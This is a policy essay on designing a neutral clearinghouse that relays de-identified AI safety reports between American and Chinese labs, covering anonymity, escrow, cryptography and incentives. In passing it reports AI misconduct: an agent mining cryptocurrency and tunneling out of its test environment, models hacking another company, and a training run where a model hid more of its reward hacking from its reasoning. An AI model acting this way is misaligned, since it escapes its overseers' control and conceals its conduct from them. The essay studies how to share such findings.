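# Neutral Clearinghouses for Safety Information Between American and Chinese AI Labs

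## What would a safety clearinghouse between American and Chinese AI labs do?

An AI safety clearinghouse collects reports about dangerous or faulty AI systems from many developers, processes them and sends them to other developers. Most of the processing is de-identification, the removal of names and details that would reveal who sent a report. The members would be frontier labs, the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI models. Because the leading labs are American and Chinese, and their governments are rivals, the clearinghouse would need to be based outside both countries. Singapore, Switzerland or an international organization could host it.

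As of early December 2026, no government, company or international organization has publicly launched a safety clearinghouse between American and Chinese AI labs, and few published proposals describe one in detail. The case for building one rests on reasoning about its design and on older arrangements in aviation, cybersecurity, nuclear power and public health.

A clearinghouse would pass safety information between American and Chinese AI companies through a third party, and most of that information would not be urgent. A separate incident channel between the two governments would carry urgent AI warnings. Washington and Beijing took up that channel in their September 2026 talks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of it as a plan on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

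### What it would carry

Three kinds of message would pass through it: incident reports, safety findings and capability warnings.

An incident report describes a specific event in which an AI system caused harm, or a near miss, in which it could have caused harm but did not. AI labs in both countries had incidents of this kind in 2026. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes a paper by a research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. An agent called ROME, still in training, tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission and opened a hidden connection out of its test environment. The incident was close to a near miss, since ROME set off its developers' security alarms and the harm recorded in OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) is some diverted computing power.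 Then in July, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

A safety finding is a research or engineering result about how models fail or how to make them safer. Hugging Face got one from the July attack. Its staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model from China instead. Clement Delangue, the chief executive, told this to the UN Security Council in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The finding comes from a single attack rather than a controlled experiment, but anyone who designs safeguards could act on it.

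A capability warning is a notice that a model can now do something dangerous, without details of the method. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and are withholding their methods. Judging by the statement, Chinese labs got the same notice as the general public.

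Anthropic does not withhold every such result. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in production. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on now, which seems to be why Anthropic withheld them. A clearinghouse would be most useful for this withheld material, but would also find it the hardest to handle, because a capable rival that learned only that a weakness exists would know it was worth searching for. The December statement notes that "American labs are not the only research labs".

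### Sharing, reporting and response

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people tend to run together. The Forum is an industry body of six American companies, which have had a voluntary agreement to share safety information among themselves since March 2025. Its May 2026 brief draws the lines roughly like this:

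| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set window | In real time |
| Direction | Many directions | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Who takes part | Industry, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

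A clearinghouse belongs in the first column. It would have no authority over its members, no law would require them to send it information, and it would produce lessons. Sending it an incident report would not be "incident reporting" in the Forum's sense, which means formally notifying a government body, normally under a legal duty. After a single event, a lab might owe a regulator a notice that names the lab and separately send the clearinghouse an anonymous account.

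Voluntary sharing needs to stay separate from mandatory reporting to regulators. The Forum warns that contributors will rationally limit what they share if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to regulatory reporting duties. A clearinghouse that passed its reports to regulators would therefore soon receive few. The Forum also holds that voluntary channels are better suited to near misses and faint early signals, which often fall below any sensible threshold for mandatory reporting. The Forum's members are the companies that mandatory reporting would bind, so they have reason to favor narrow mandates. But Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, whose country mostly uses these models rather than building them, has made a similar point, saying that near misses may not trigger existing requirements but everyone can still learn from them.

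A clearinghouse is poorly suited to emergency response, because reading a report, stripping out sensitive details, checking it and relaying it would take too long to help anyone contain an agent loose in a network. For emergencies, Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a direct line between the governments. It defines an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers human life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. ROME would not qualify, and the Hugging Face hack probably would not either. The paper also proposes routine exchanges between emergencies to keep the line in working order, so the governments might use it for some lesser matters. Still, most of what engineers could learn from falls below the paper's threshold, and a clearinghouse would exist to share that information.

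Capability warnings strain this tidy placement a little. They are information sharing in form, but some of them lose their value within days.

### Why rivals might want a third party

Labs in the two countries face some of the same failures. ROME and the OpenAI models came from different companies under different laws, but both did something their developers had not intended. Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that leading scientists in both Silicon Valley and Shanghai do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. He argues that limited sharing of information about emerging threats, and of ways to detect dangerous capabilities, makes sense even without any trust between the governments. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he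 suggests, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

During the Cold War, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) attributes this exchange in the early 1960s to a clear shared interest in avoiding accidental escalation and to the simplicity of the early devices, which American experts could explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Safety techniques for large AI models can rarely be shared as easily without revealing details of the models themselves.

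Even if their interests overlap, the labs would face several obstacles to talking directly. One is that private talks between competitors look like collusion. Even the Forum's six members, all from one country, needed a legal structure to keep their sharing within antitrust law. Another is that safety information can help the other side in ways the sharer did not intend. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. It counts as a safety technique, but it would work just as well for training a model in Chinese Communist Party ideology. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a subtler leak, "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which one side accidentally reveals how advanced its offensive or dual-use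 AI is. For example, an engineer who explains how her team contained a misbehaving agent also reveals what the agent could do. The talks would also start with little trust. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a relationship already burdened by accusations of AI theft.

Labs also fear that what they admit will be used against them. According to the Forum, sharing quickly loses value once participants expect regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. Rivalry between states makes each of these worse. A Chinese lab's account of losing control of an agent could be used in Washington to argue for tighter export controls, the laws that restrict sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In Beijing, an American lab's account could be cited as proof of recklessness.

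OpenAI said publicly in an August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack. That admission is useful to any lab that runs agents, but a plaintiff could use it too. Because the hack had struck another company, it was harder to keep quiet about than a near miss that no outsider saw. A clearinghouse would add very little by repeating what labs already publish, so its value depends on the reports they would otherwise keep private.

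An intermediary would relieve some of these worries but not others. Rival engineers would not have to meet, and removing the lab's name from a report would make it less risky to admit something. Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation on AI safety may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner openings such as a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure. A clearinghouse would reduce the contact that the last risk depends on. But it would not change a report's content, so a finding that makes models more capable would still do so. The staff would therefore need enough expertise to decide which messages to anonymize and which to refuse.

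The need for a clearinghouse also depends on the type of message. Researchers in the two countries already share safety findings publicly. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, including on AI safety, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Incident reports and capability warnings have no comparable channel, so the argument for a clearinghouse is stronger for them.

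There are still reasons to prefer direct contact. Karson and Koh want only two parties on their line because a small number makes coordination easier and keeps out competing political agendas. A clearinghouse would add a host country with a government of its own. Anonymity is also a drawback. Sheehan wants contact between the two countries both to make systems safer in each and to let each side see how seriously the other takes the risks. An anonymous report of a runaway agent can help a Chinese engineer repair her test environment, but it cannot show Chinese officials whether any particular American lab is testing for the problem.

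### Proposals that come close

Most published ideas for American and Chinese cooperation on AI risk are for cooperation between governments. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses two. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would constrain AI development in China and, modestly, in the United States. The industry analyst Paul Triolo imagines a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* calls for a neutral body, but it would set standards for testing models, not relay reports. Roytburg writes that at the Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a global alert system, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, asked for fast, shared incident reporting.

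Wong's proposal is the closest so far to such a clearinghouse. On October 28, 2026, at a virtual leaders' meeting that Norway and Finland hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission, he proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, with aviation as the model. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that participation would be voluntary and that any exchange would respect security and commercial sensitivities.

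Unlike a clearinghouse for labs, this would be an exchange between countries. Many of the reports would come from the governments and businesses that use AI, because Wong complains that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. Finland and Norway promised talks among experts, but they gave no timetable and did not say they had accepted the pilot, which has not launched.

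### A short list of members

On the American side, the Forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the main lab outside it is Elon Musk's xAI. The best-known Chinese developers are Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu AI. Together they are about a dozen organizations, not all of which are at the frontier at any one time. This concentration worries the countries that depend on these organizations. Singapore's digital minister said in a speech that when something goes wrong, policymakers elsewhere may know little about how the systems work (Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*).

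A short list of labs makes a clearinghouse easier to negotiate, since a dozen signatures would cover most of the field. It also makes re-identification easier, because with so few possible senders, a reader needs few clues to work out who sent a report. If the content shows only that a report came from one of the seven American labs, a random guess would be right one time in seven. If the report described an agent that mined cryptocurrency through a hidden tunnel, anyone who had read the news in March would know which lab sent it.

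## How would a report pass from one lab to another without naming its source?

The clearinghouse would receive the report over a secure connection, authenticate the sender, screen the text for dangerous or commercially valuable detail, remove anything that identifies the lab, and release the result to the other lab. It would then relay questions back to the sender and finally delete its record of who the sender was. Screening the text and removing identifying details would be the hardest steps, because a report that is safe to send to a competitor in a rival country may contain little that an engineer can use.

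### The design choices

How the steps work depends on what kind of reporting system the founders want. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and dams, and set out seven dimensions on which such systems differ. A clearinghouse between rival labs would probably settle them like this:

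| Dimension | Options | Likely choice for a clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Frontier labs at both ends |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, and some security |
| Level of risk materialization | Hazards (flaws in a system), situations (flaws exposed to the outside world), near misses, harm events | All four, but mostly near misses |
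| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Action after a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing among members |

Anonymity is the hardest of these choices. In an open system everyone can see who sent a report, in a confidential one only certain people can, such as the operator's staff, and in an anonymous one only the reporter knows. Full anonymity would protect a lab best if the files leaked, but Wei and Heim note that it can make follow-up investigation difficult or impossible. Without some of the cryptography described below, the staff also couldn't tell a member's report from a forgery. The more practical starting point is a confidential system in which the staff know the sender temporarily and the other members never find out.

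### From intake to deletion

Someone at the lab would fill in a form with fixed fields (what the system did, what the engineers had expected, how they noticed, what fixed it), encrypt it and upload it to the clearinghouse. Fixed fields leave less room than a free narrative for writing habits that could identify the lab. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a lab's safety incident reports to other developers describe the hazard but omit the model's architecture, training methods, compute and data. Removing these details before the upload is safest, because they then can't be stolen from the clearinghouse.

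The staff then check the report's digital signature to confirm that the sender is a member, because a forged report could set a dozen labs looking for a flaw that does not exist. The check takes seconds, after which an intake officer gives the report a case number and stores the lab's name separately from the text. The analysts see the case number but not the name. This gives the sender only limited protection, because an analyst who knows the field well enough to screen a report will often be able to guess who wrote it.

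Screening comes before de-identification so that anything too dangerous to pass on reaches as few people as possible. De-identification begins with the names of labs, models, products and people, which are easy to find and delete. Indirect clues, such as a date, the size of a training run or a piece of internal vocabulary, take longer. Kolt and colleagues warn that readers can sometimes infer the developer from the evaluations it ran. Language is also a clue, because a report in Chinese would point to the Chinese labs, about half the members. The staff would therefore have to rewrite every report in one house style, issue it in both languages and make sure that neither version reads like a translation.

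The clearinghouse would send the finished text to all members at once, including the lab that wrote it, because members could otherwise identify that lab by comparing inboxes. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute information should receive any, which would discourage free riding. In so small a group, though, a published list of the quarter's contributors would help members guess who wrote a report. Kolt and colleagues would also give trusted government bodies a version that names the developers. A clearinghouse between rivals could hardly do that, since each lab would then have to worry about both governments.

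Recipients will have questions, which the clearinghouse can forward to the sender under the case number. The sender can answer fully, answer in part or stay silent. The staff also need to screen the questions, because every answer adds a clue to the sender's identity. A competitor could ask an innocent-looking question that only one lab would answer in a particular way, such as what make of chip the run used.

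After a set period, perhaps sixty days, the staff would destroy the record that ties the case number to the lab, so that neither a thief nor a court could get the name from it. But the staff could then no longer go back to the lab when the fix it recommended failed somewhere else, or notice that one member kept sending poor reports.

### What the screeners would cut

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a sorting scheme for a friendlier setting. It covers what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should share with an international network of such institutes. Thurnherr sorts each item by whether it could include proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or raise national security risks. If both answers are clearly no, the item is a "No Brainer" and the institutes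 should share it by default. If either answer is yes, the item is "High Trust" and they should withhold it by default. Uncertain cases fall into a "Gray Area" and are decided individually.

In her scheme, the No Brainers include definitions of an AI incident, standards for risk management and software for running evaluations. The Gray Area includes preliminary safety research, detailed evaluation methods, capability forecasts and test results from released models. High Trust information includes model weights, test results from unreleased models and detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies.

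China did not belong to that network, so a clearinghouse with Chinese and American members should be stricter than Thurnherr is. This is a problem because her strictest tier already contains some of the reports a clearinghouse would most want, though she says less detailed versions of the cyber reports might be shareable.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes two limits on official talks. He wants the two countries to compare how they test models, including how they organize red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. But he says neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge it feeds into models in dual-use fields such as biology. The first limit would affect many incident reports,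 since the natural way to describe a failed safeguard is to quote the prompt that got past it. Screeners could delete the prompt and pass on only the kind of weakness and the repair.

Singer also argues that officials should rely on AI developers to keep such talks from accidentally revealing intellectual property. The sending lab should likewise approve the final text before release, because its engineers know better than any screener what a competitor could infer from a stray detail.

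### A finding from Google as a test case

Models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which it had accidentally also applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the wider safety work, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same.

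Google chose to publish this. If it had sent the finding to a clearinghouse instead, the relayed version might have read:

> In a small training run, a developer penalized a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly let the penalty reach the model's written reasoning. The model came to mention shortcuts less than half as often, but showed no sign of taking fewer. By the end it left more than a third of them unmentioned, up from about a tenth. In a similar run without the mistake, mentions held steady. Other labs may want to check whether their graders can see the reasoning.

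This keeps the mistake, the effect, its rough size, the comparison and the remedy. Google's name, the model's name and the date have to go. So does Google's phrase "thought visibility", because much of the field would write "chain of thought". The exact percentages also have to go, because "more than a third" is almost as useful to an engineer as 36.4%, and the precise figure would let readers trace the report to Google if Google later published it.

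A screener who literally applied the rule from Kolt and colleagues against disclosing training methods would delete the whole finding, because it is about a training method. The screener would need to separate the mistake, which any lab could make, from the rest of the method, which Google would want to keep secret. Under Thurnherr's test, the finding probably belongs in the Gray Area, as safety research with some proprietary content. Sharing it also carries a small risk of misuse, since a developer could learn one way to make its model's reasoning look clean to an auditor. The warning still seems worth sending, because a lab that unknowingly made the same mistake would trust its model's reasoning more even though that reasoning had become less informative.

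The recipients would lose some means of judging the result. They would want to know how the developer detected a shortcut and how many tasks the run covered. Wei and Heim point out that near-miss reports need enough supplementary information for others to learn from them. That information also contains the clues to which lab sent the report.

Even the trimmed version contains a clue to its source. Cheng observes that Gemini models generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. A recipient who knew this might guess that training pressure on the reasoning had produced that control, and so suspect Google.

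### How few clues it takes

Suppose five labs are equally likely to have sent a report, so each starts at 20%. The text contains a clue that is eight times as likely to appear in a report from Lab A as in one from any other lab. Before the clue, the odds that A sent the report are 1 to 4. Multiplying by eight makes them 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. A second clue, independent of the first and three times as likely to appear in a report from A, raises the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%.

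More generally, if there are *n* equally likely senders and the ratios of the clues multiply to *k*, the probability that A is the sender is *k* / (*k* + *n* − 1). The same two clues do much less damage in a larger group:

| Possible senders | Before any clue | After the first clue | After both clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 86% |
| 12 | 8% | 42% | 69% |
| 50 | 2% | 14% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.2% |

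NASA's confidential aviation reporting system draws on a pool of reporters closer to the bottom row, but a clearinghouse for frontier labs would have to work with a pool like those in the top two rows.

In practice, the source could be somewhat harder or easier to identify than this. Clues are often related. A lab's vocabulary and its favorite evaluation may both come from the same team, and multiplying their ratios then makes the probability too high. But each member that receives the report can rule itself out. With five members, that leaves four candidates, and the same two clues raise the probability that Lab A is the source to 89%. An official who wants tighter export controls, or a salesman at a rival company, may act on that without proof.

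### Blurring the clues

Less specific wording weakens each clue. If rewriting cuts the first clue's ratio from eight to two and the second's from three to one and a half, the probability that Lab A is the source, out of five labs, is 43% rather than 86%. But the report also becomes less useful. An engineer can act on "the grader could see the reasoning" but not on "a configuration error affected transparency".

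Delaying a report makes it harder to identify the source from the timing. If a lab withdraws a product on Tuesday and an anonymous report about a similar product goes out on Thursday, members will connect them. After three months, the connection is weaker. If the report describes a training mistake like Google's, another lab might spoil a run or two during the delay. A capability warning could lose most of its value in that time.

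Batching means holding reports and releasing several together, which hides when each one arrived. It does little to hide the source of a report as distinctive as one about ROME, which would stand out in a batch of any size. The staff could wait for reports from at least three labs before releasing a batch, but with about a dozen members, the third lab's report might take a long time to arrive.

If the clearinghouse gave each member a lasting pseudonym, such as "Lab 4", recipients could also combine clues from all of that lab's reports, and one correct guess would reveal the source of every report. Each report therefore needs a new case number. Recipients then cannot tell whether ten similar reports come from ten labs or from one that is unusually careless or unusually honest about its problems.

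### Mailbox, analyst or escrow

The design described so far is a mailbox, which relays reports one at a time after cleaning them. It is the fastest design and keeps the most detail, but each report has a single author, whom the other members can try to identify.

In a second design, analysts pool reports from several labs and issue digests of what the reports have in common. An episode in 2026 suggests that this could reveal when separate reports describe the same issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests that a company called Irregular ran in May 2026, during which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real systems. News reports treated these as separate breakouts. Irregular, which had told the developers in late July, later confirmed that they were all the same issue. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured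 test environment, which had live internet access although the models' instructions described a simulation. The four labs disclosed their parts separately over seven weeks, with Google last.

A clearinghouse that only forwarded reports would have sent out four alarming ones about four models. An analyst who had read all four could have sent a single report about a test environment, which would have been more accurate and more useful to any lab that hires outside testers.

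If three of five labs contributed to a pooled item and the digest gives that number, a recipient with no other clues would put the chance that any particular lab contributed at 60%, compared with 20% for a report from a single lab. Labs may still prefer pooling because none of them is alone in having had the problem.

An information escrow relies on the same preference. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes an arrangement in which a person gives sensitive information to a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only if conditions set in advance are met. The paper's main example is sexual harassment. A victim who fears being the only accuser places her complaint in escrow, and the intermediary passes it to the authorities only when at least one other person has deposited a complaint about the same man. When she deposits her complaint, she does not know whether it is the first.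 The arrangement reduces what the paper calls the first-mover disadvantage, the extra risk of speaking up first. It also makes the complaints stronger evidence, because the second person could not have copied the first.

For AI labs, the escrow would hold a report until another lab deposited a matching one, then release both. With a threshold of two, the second deposit about Irregular's tests would have triggered the release. The design also suits the withheld cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December, because a sealed deposit would not prompt rivals to search for them, as a mailbox notice would. If a second lab finds the same weakness, the agent could notify only those two labs, which already know about it.

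Ayres and Unkovic acknowledge that the idea has drawbacks. An escrow delays information, and some deposits are never matched and so never released. People who would otherwise have complained directly may use the escrow instead, so the authorities could hear less. They therefore want depositors to keep the right to go ahead alone. They expect this kind of escrow to help most where people underreport and where more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing. When they wrote, nobody had yet used one, so their case was largely theoretical.

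Frontier labs probably meet the first condition but only sometimes meet the second. Several labs may make the same training mistake, but a freak accident or a dangerous capability unique to the leading model would involve only one lab, so an escrow could withhold the most urgent warning. The four Irregular reports matched because the labs shared a supplier, and all four labs were American. American and Chinese labs probably share fewer suppliers, so matches between them would be rarer.

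Matching is also harder than in a harassment case, where the escrow agent compares names. An agent comparing AI failures would have to decide whether one lab's "unverbalized reward hacking" is the same as another lab's "hidden cheating", possibly in two languages. Members could tag each deposit from an agreed list of failure types, but unrelated reports will match if the types are broad, and almost none will match if they are narrow. Storing identities is also a problem, because a deposit may wait years for a match, and the staff must keep the sender's name until then if they will need to contact the lab.

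| | Mailbox | Analyst | Escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes out | One cleaned report at a time | A digest of pooled reports | Matching reports from two or more labs |
| Speed | Days | Weeks or months | Unpredictable, possibly never |
| Secrecy | Weakest, with one author to look for | Better when several labs contribute | Strongest before release, and shared exposure after it |
| Usefulness | Most detail | Patterns across labs | Corroborated reports, but few of them |

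A clearinghouse could use all three methods, sending ordinary findings to the analysts by default, urgent reports through the mailbox, and material that a lab would otherwise withhold to the escrow. The sender should choose the method and be able to change it, so that a lab whose deposit has sat unmatched for six months can move it to the mailbox.

### What cryptography could add

Some of these arrangements require members to trust the staff with the sender's identity, but cryptography can reduce how much the staff need to know. With a group signature, each member signs with its own private key, and anyone can check the signature against a single public key for the whole group. A valid signature shows that some member wrote the report without showing which one. The clearinghouse could then authenticate reports without keeping an identity record that it would later have to delete. The sender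 could still receive questions through a drop box that only it can open.

Group signatures normally include a tracing key that can reveal the signer in cases of abuse. Members could split the key between two trustees in different countries so that neither could use it alone. A related tool, the ring signature, has no tracing key, which gives more secrecy but would let a member send false reports without consequence. Neither tool hides clues in the text itself, so a report full of Google's vocabulary would still point to Google.

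Private matching could do part of the escrow agent's job. In the basic form, two parties run a joint computation that shows them only the entries their lists have in common. Labs could compare lists of tagged failures this way without giving either list to an intermediary. The tags have to match exactly, so labs would still need a common language for describing failures.

A lab could also abuse private matching by entering failures it had never experienced, such as a weakness in a particular cipher, to see whether a rival's list contained them. Limiting the number of entries would slow this down. A human escrow agent could do more to prevent it by requiring evidence with each deposit and examining it before telling either lab about a match, but the agent would then have to see the material that private matching was meant to hide.

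## Why would a lab report to it, or believe what it relays?

When a lab reports a failure, most of the benefit goes to its competitors. Its engineers spend time on the report, and if readers trace it back to the lab, the lab may lose reputation or part of its lead. The labs that receive the report may distrust it, because it could come from a competitor that would gain if they slowed down.

### What a report costs the sender

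*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) treats the sharing of cybersecurity information as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In its simplest example, each company gains a fixed amount from every other company that shares and loses a fixed amount if it shares itself. Suppose there are twelve labs, the gain is 1 and the loss is 5. If all of them share, each gains 11 and loses 5, for a net gain of 6. If none share, each gets nothing. But a lab that stays silent while the others share gains 11 and loses nothing. Whatever the others do, a lab is better off by 5 if it stays silent, so in a single round no lab shares, although all would be better off if every lab did.

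Repeated sharing can change this. Suppose the labs share every quarter, and a lab caught withholding loses access for good. If the staff always caught withholding, reporting would be the better choice for any lab that valued next quarter's benefits at least 45% as much as this quarter's. If they caught it one time in five, the threshold would be 81%. A lab that expected to pull decisively ahead within a year might not value later quarters that much.

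Naghizadeh and Liu propose a rating system that imperfectly measures how honest and complete each member's reports are. A clearinghouse that deletes senders' names from reports could still keep a running score for each lab in a separate record. But the score would be based on what the lab sent, and the staff would rarely know what it had withheld.

Giving access only to contributors, as Kolt and colleagues suggest, has a similar weakness, since a lab could qualify with a trivial report. It would also shut out a lab that truly had nothing to report that quarter. The staff could accept a signed statement that nothing reportable had happened, which would at least make it riskier to hide an incident that might be discovered later. *Shall we collaborate?* (2016) discusses both reciprocity and regulation as remedies for free riding, but no regulator has authority over both American and Chinese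 labs.

A better incentive may be something that only the reporting lab receives, such as a private diagnosis of its failure from clearinghouse staff who have seen similar ones elsewhere. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) makes a related suggestion for a government incident database, which could encourage reports by sending back trend analysis and bulletins on good practice.

Protection from punishment reduces what a lab loses by reporting. Fear of liability leads companies to bury what they find, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. If legal protection and de-identification cut the loss in the example from 5 to 1, a lab that faced a one-in-five chance of detection would need to value next quarter at only 33% of this one, down from 81%. But de-identification also removes any public credit for reporting, so customers can't reward the labs that do it. Companies may share more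 if customers reward them for it, according to earlier work by Gal-Or and Ghose that Naghizadeh and Liu cite.

### Warnings that reveal a lead

Another disadvantage of sending a capability warning is that it suggests how far ahead the sender is. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Competitors learned about the danger, but they also learned that Anthropic had a model that could find such vulnerabilities.

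Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this problem. A lab with verifiable evidence of a hazard decides whether to warn. A warning lets defenders repair the weakness, but it may also lead a rival to speed up its own research. The speedup hurts advanced labs most, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced labs with evidence issue a public warning, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. When Ding adds a confidential channel to the defenders, reporting rises to 31% among advanced labs and 33% among less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. The inputs are invented, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

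Ding's result supports a confidential channel, but it assumes that the rival cannot see what passes through it. In a clearinghouse, the rival is a member and would learn what is now possible even from an unsigned warning. A clearinghouse would therefore do better to send such a warning first to the people who can fix the weakness, and to other labs later or not at all.

In Ding's model, a lab without outside rewards warns publicly only when the repairs reduce its accident risk by more than the rival's acceleration raises it. Subsidies and legal safe harbors lead to more public warnings but also more racing, and past a certain point they raise the risk of an accident. Rewarding confidential reports as much as public warnings avoids this in the model. The rewards that help with ordinary incident reports could therefore do harm if they favored public capability warnings.

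### Why a rival might doubt it

The simplest reason to send a false alarm is to make a competitor pause. Chinese labs have some grounds to suspect that American labs want this. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complains that Anthropic advised Washington in a May policy paper to take tougher measures to slow China's AI development. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry objected in September to a call by Anthropic's chief executive to curb Chinese AI, part of his wider argument for a global slowdown. A Chinese engineer who then received an alarming message from an unnamed lab might reasonably wonder whether it was part of the same campaign.

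Some of the distrust is commercial rather than national. Ding notes that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

Chinese officials take some American capabilities seriously. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. This is weak evidence that a Chinese lab would believe a warning from an American one, since a security minister has his own reasons to stress foreign threats. Warnings about a rival's products are also hard to separate from competition. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how in July Beijing called Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, a security back door, while committees of the US House of Representatives investigated American companies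 that used cheap Chinese models.

De-identification gives readers more reason to doubt a warning, because they must judge it by its text alone. They can't consider the lab's record or motives, and the lab doesn't risk its reputation by sending it.

Labs can check many safety findings themselves, so for those it hardly matters whether they trust the clearinghouse. For example, a lab told that its graders might be able to see a model's reasoning can check its own training setup. A lab has to trust the message when checking is expensive or impossible, as with advice to abandon a training method or a warning that an unnamed model can now hack into power stations.

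### How often a warning would be right

Suppose members worry about 1,000 possible hazards, of which 20% are real. Labs report 90% of the real ones, and someone sends a false warning, by mistake or on purpose, for 20% of the others. The 200 real hazards produce 180 warnings and the other 800 produce 160, so 180 of the 340 warnings, or 53%, are correct.

Suppose the clearinghouse checks each warning and passes on 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. From 180 true warnings and 160 false ones, it would pass on 144 true and 16 false, so 90% of the warnings that reach members would be true.

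That could change what a lab does. Suppose pausing a training run costs $10 million and prevents a $15 million loss if the hazard is real. The pause prevents an average loss of $7.9 million if the hazard is 53% likely to be real, as with the unchecked warning, and $13.5 million if it is 90% likely, as with the checked one. The lab should therefore pause only for the checked warning.

The result depends on the inputs:

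| Change to the example | Right without a check | Right after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 90% |
| Only 5% of hazards are real | 19% | 65% |
| False alarms come 50% of the time | 31% | 78% |
| Senders learn to fool the check, which passes 40% of false warnings | 53% | 69% |

The last row is the most worrying for a clearinghouse between rivals. A lab that wants to deceive its competitors will study what the staff look for and shape its reports to pass, which makes deception harder to catch than an honest mistake.

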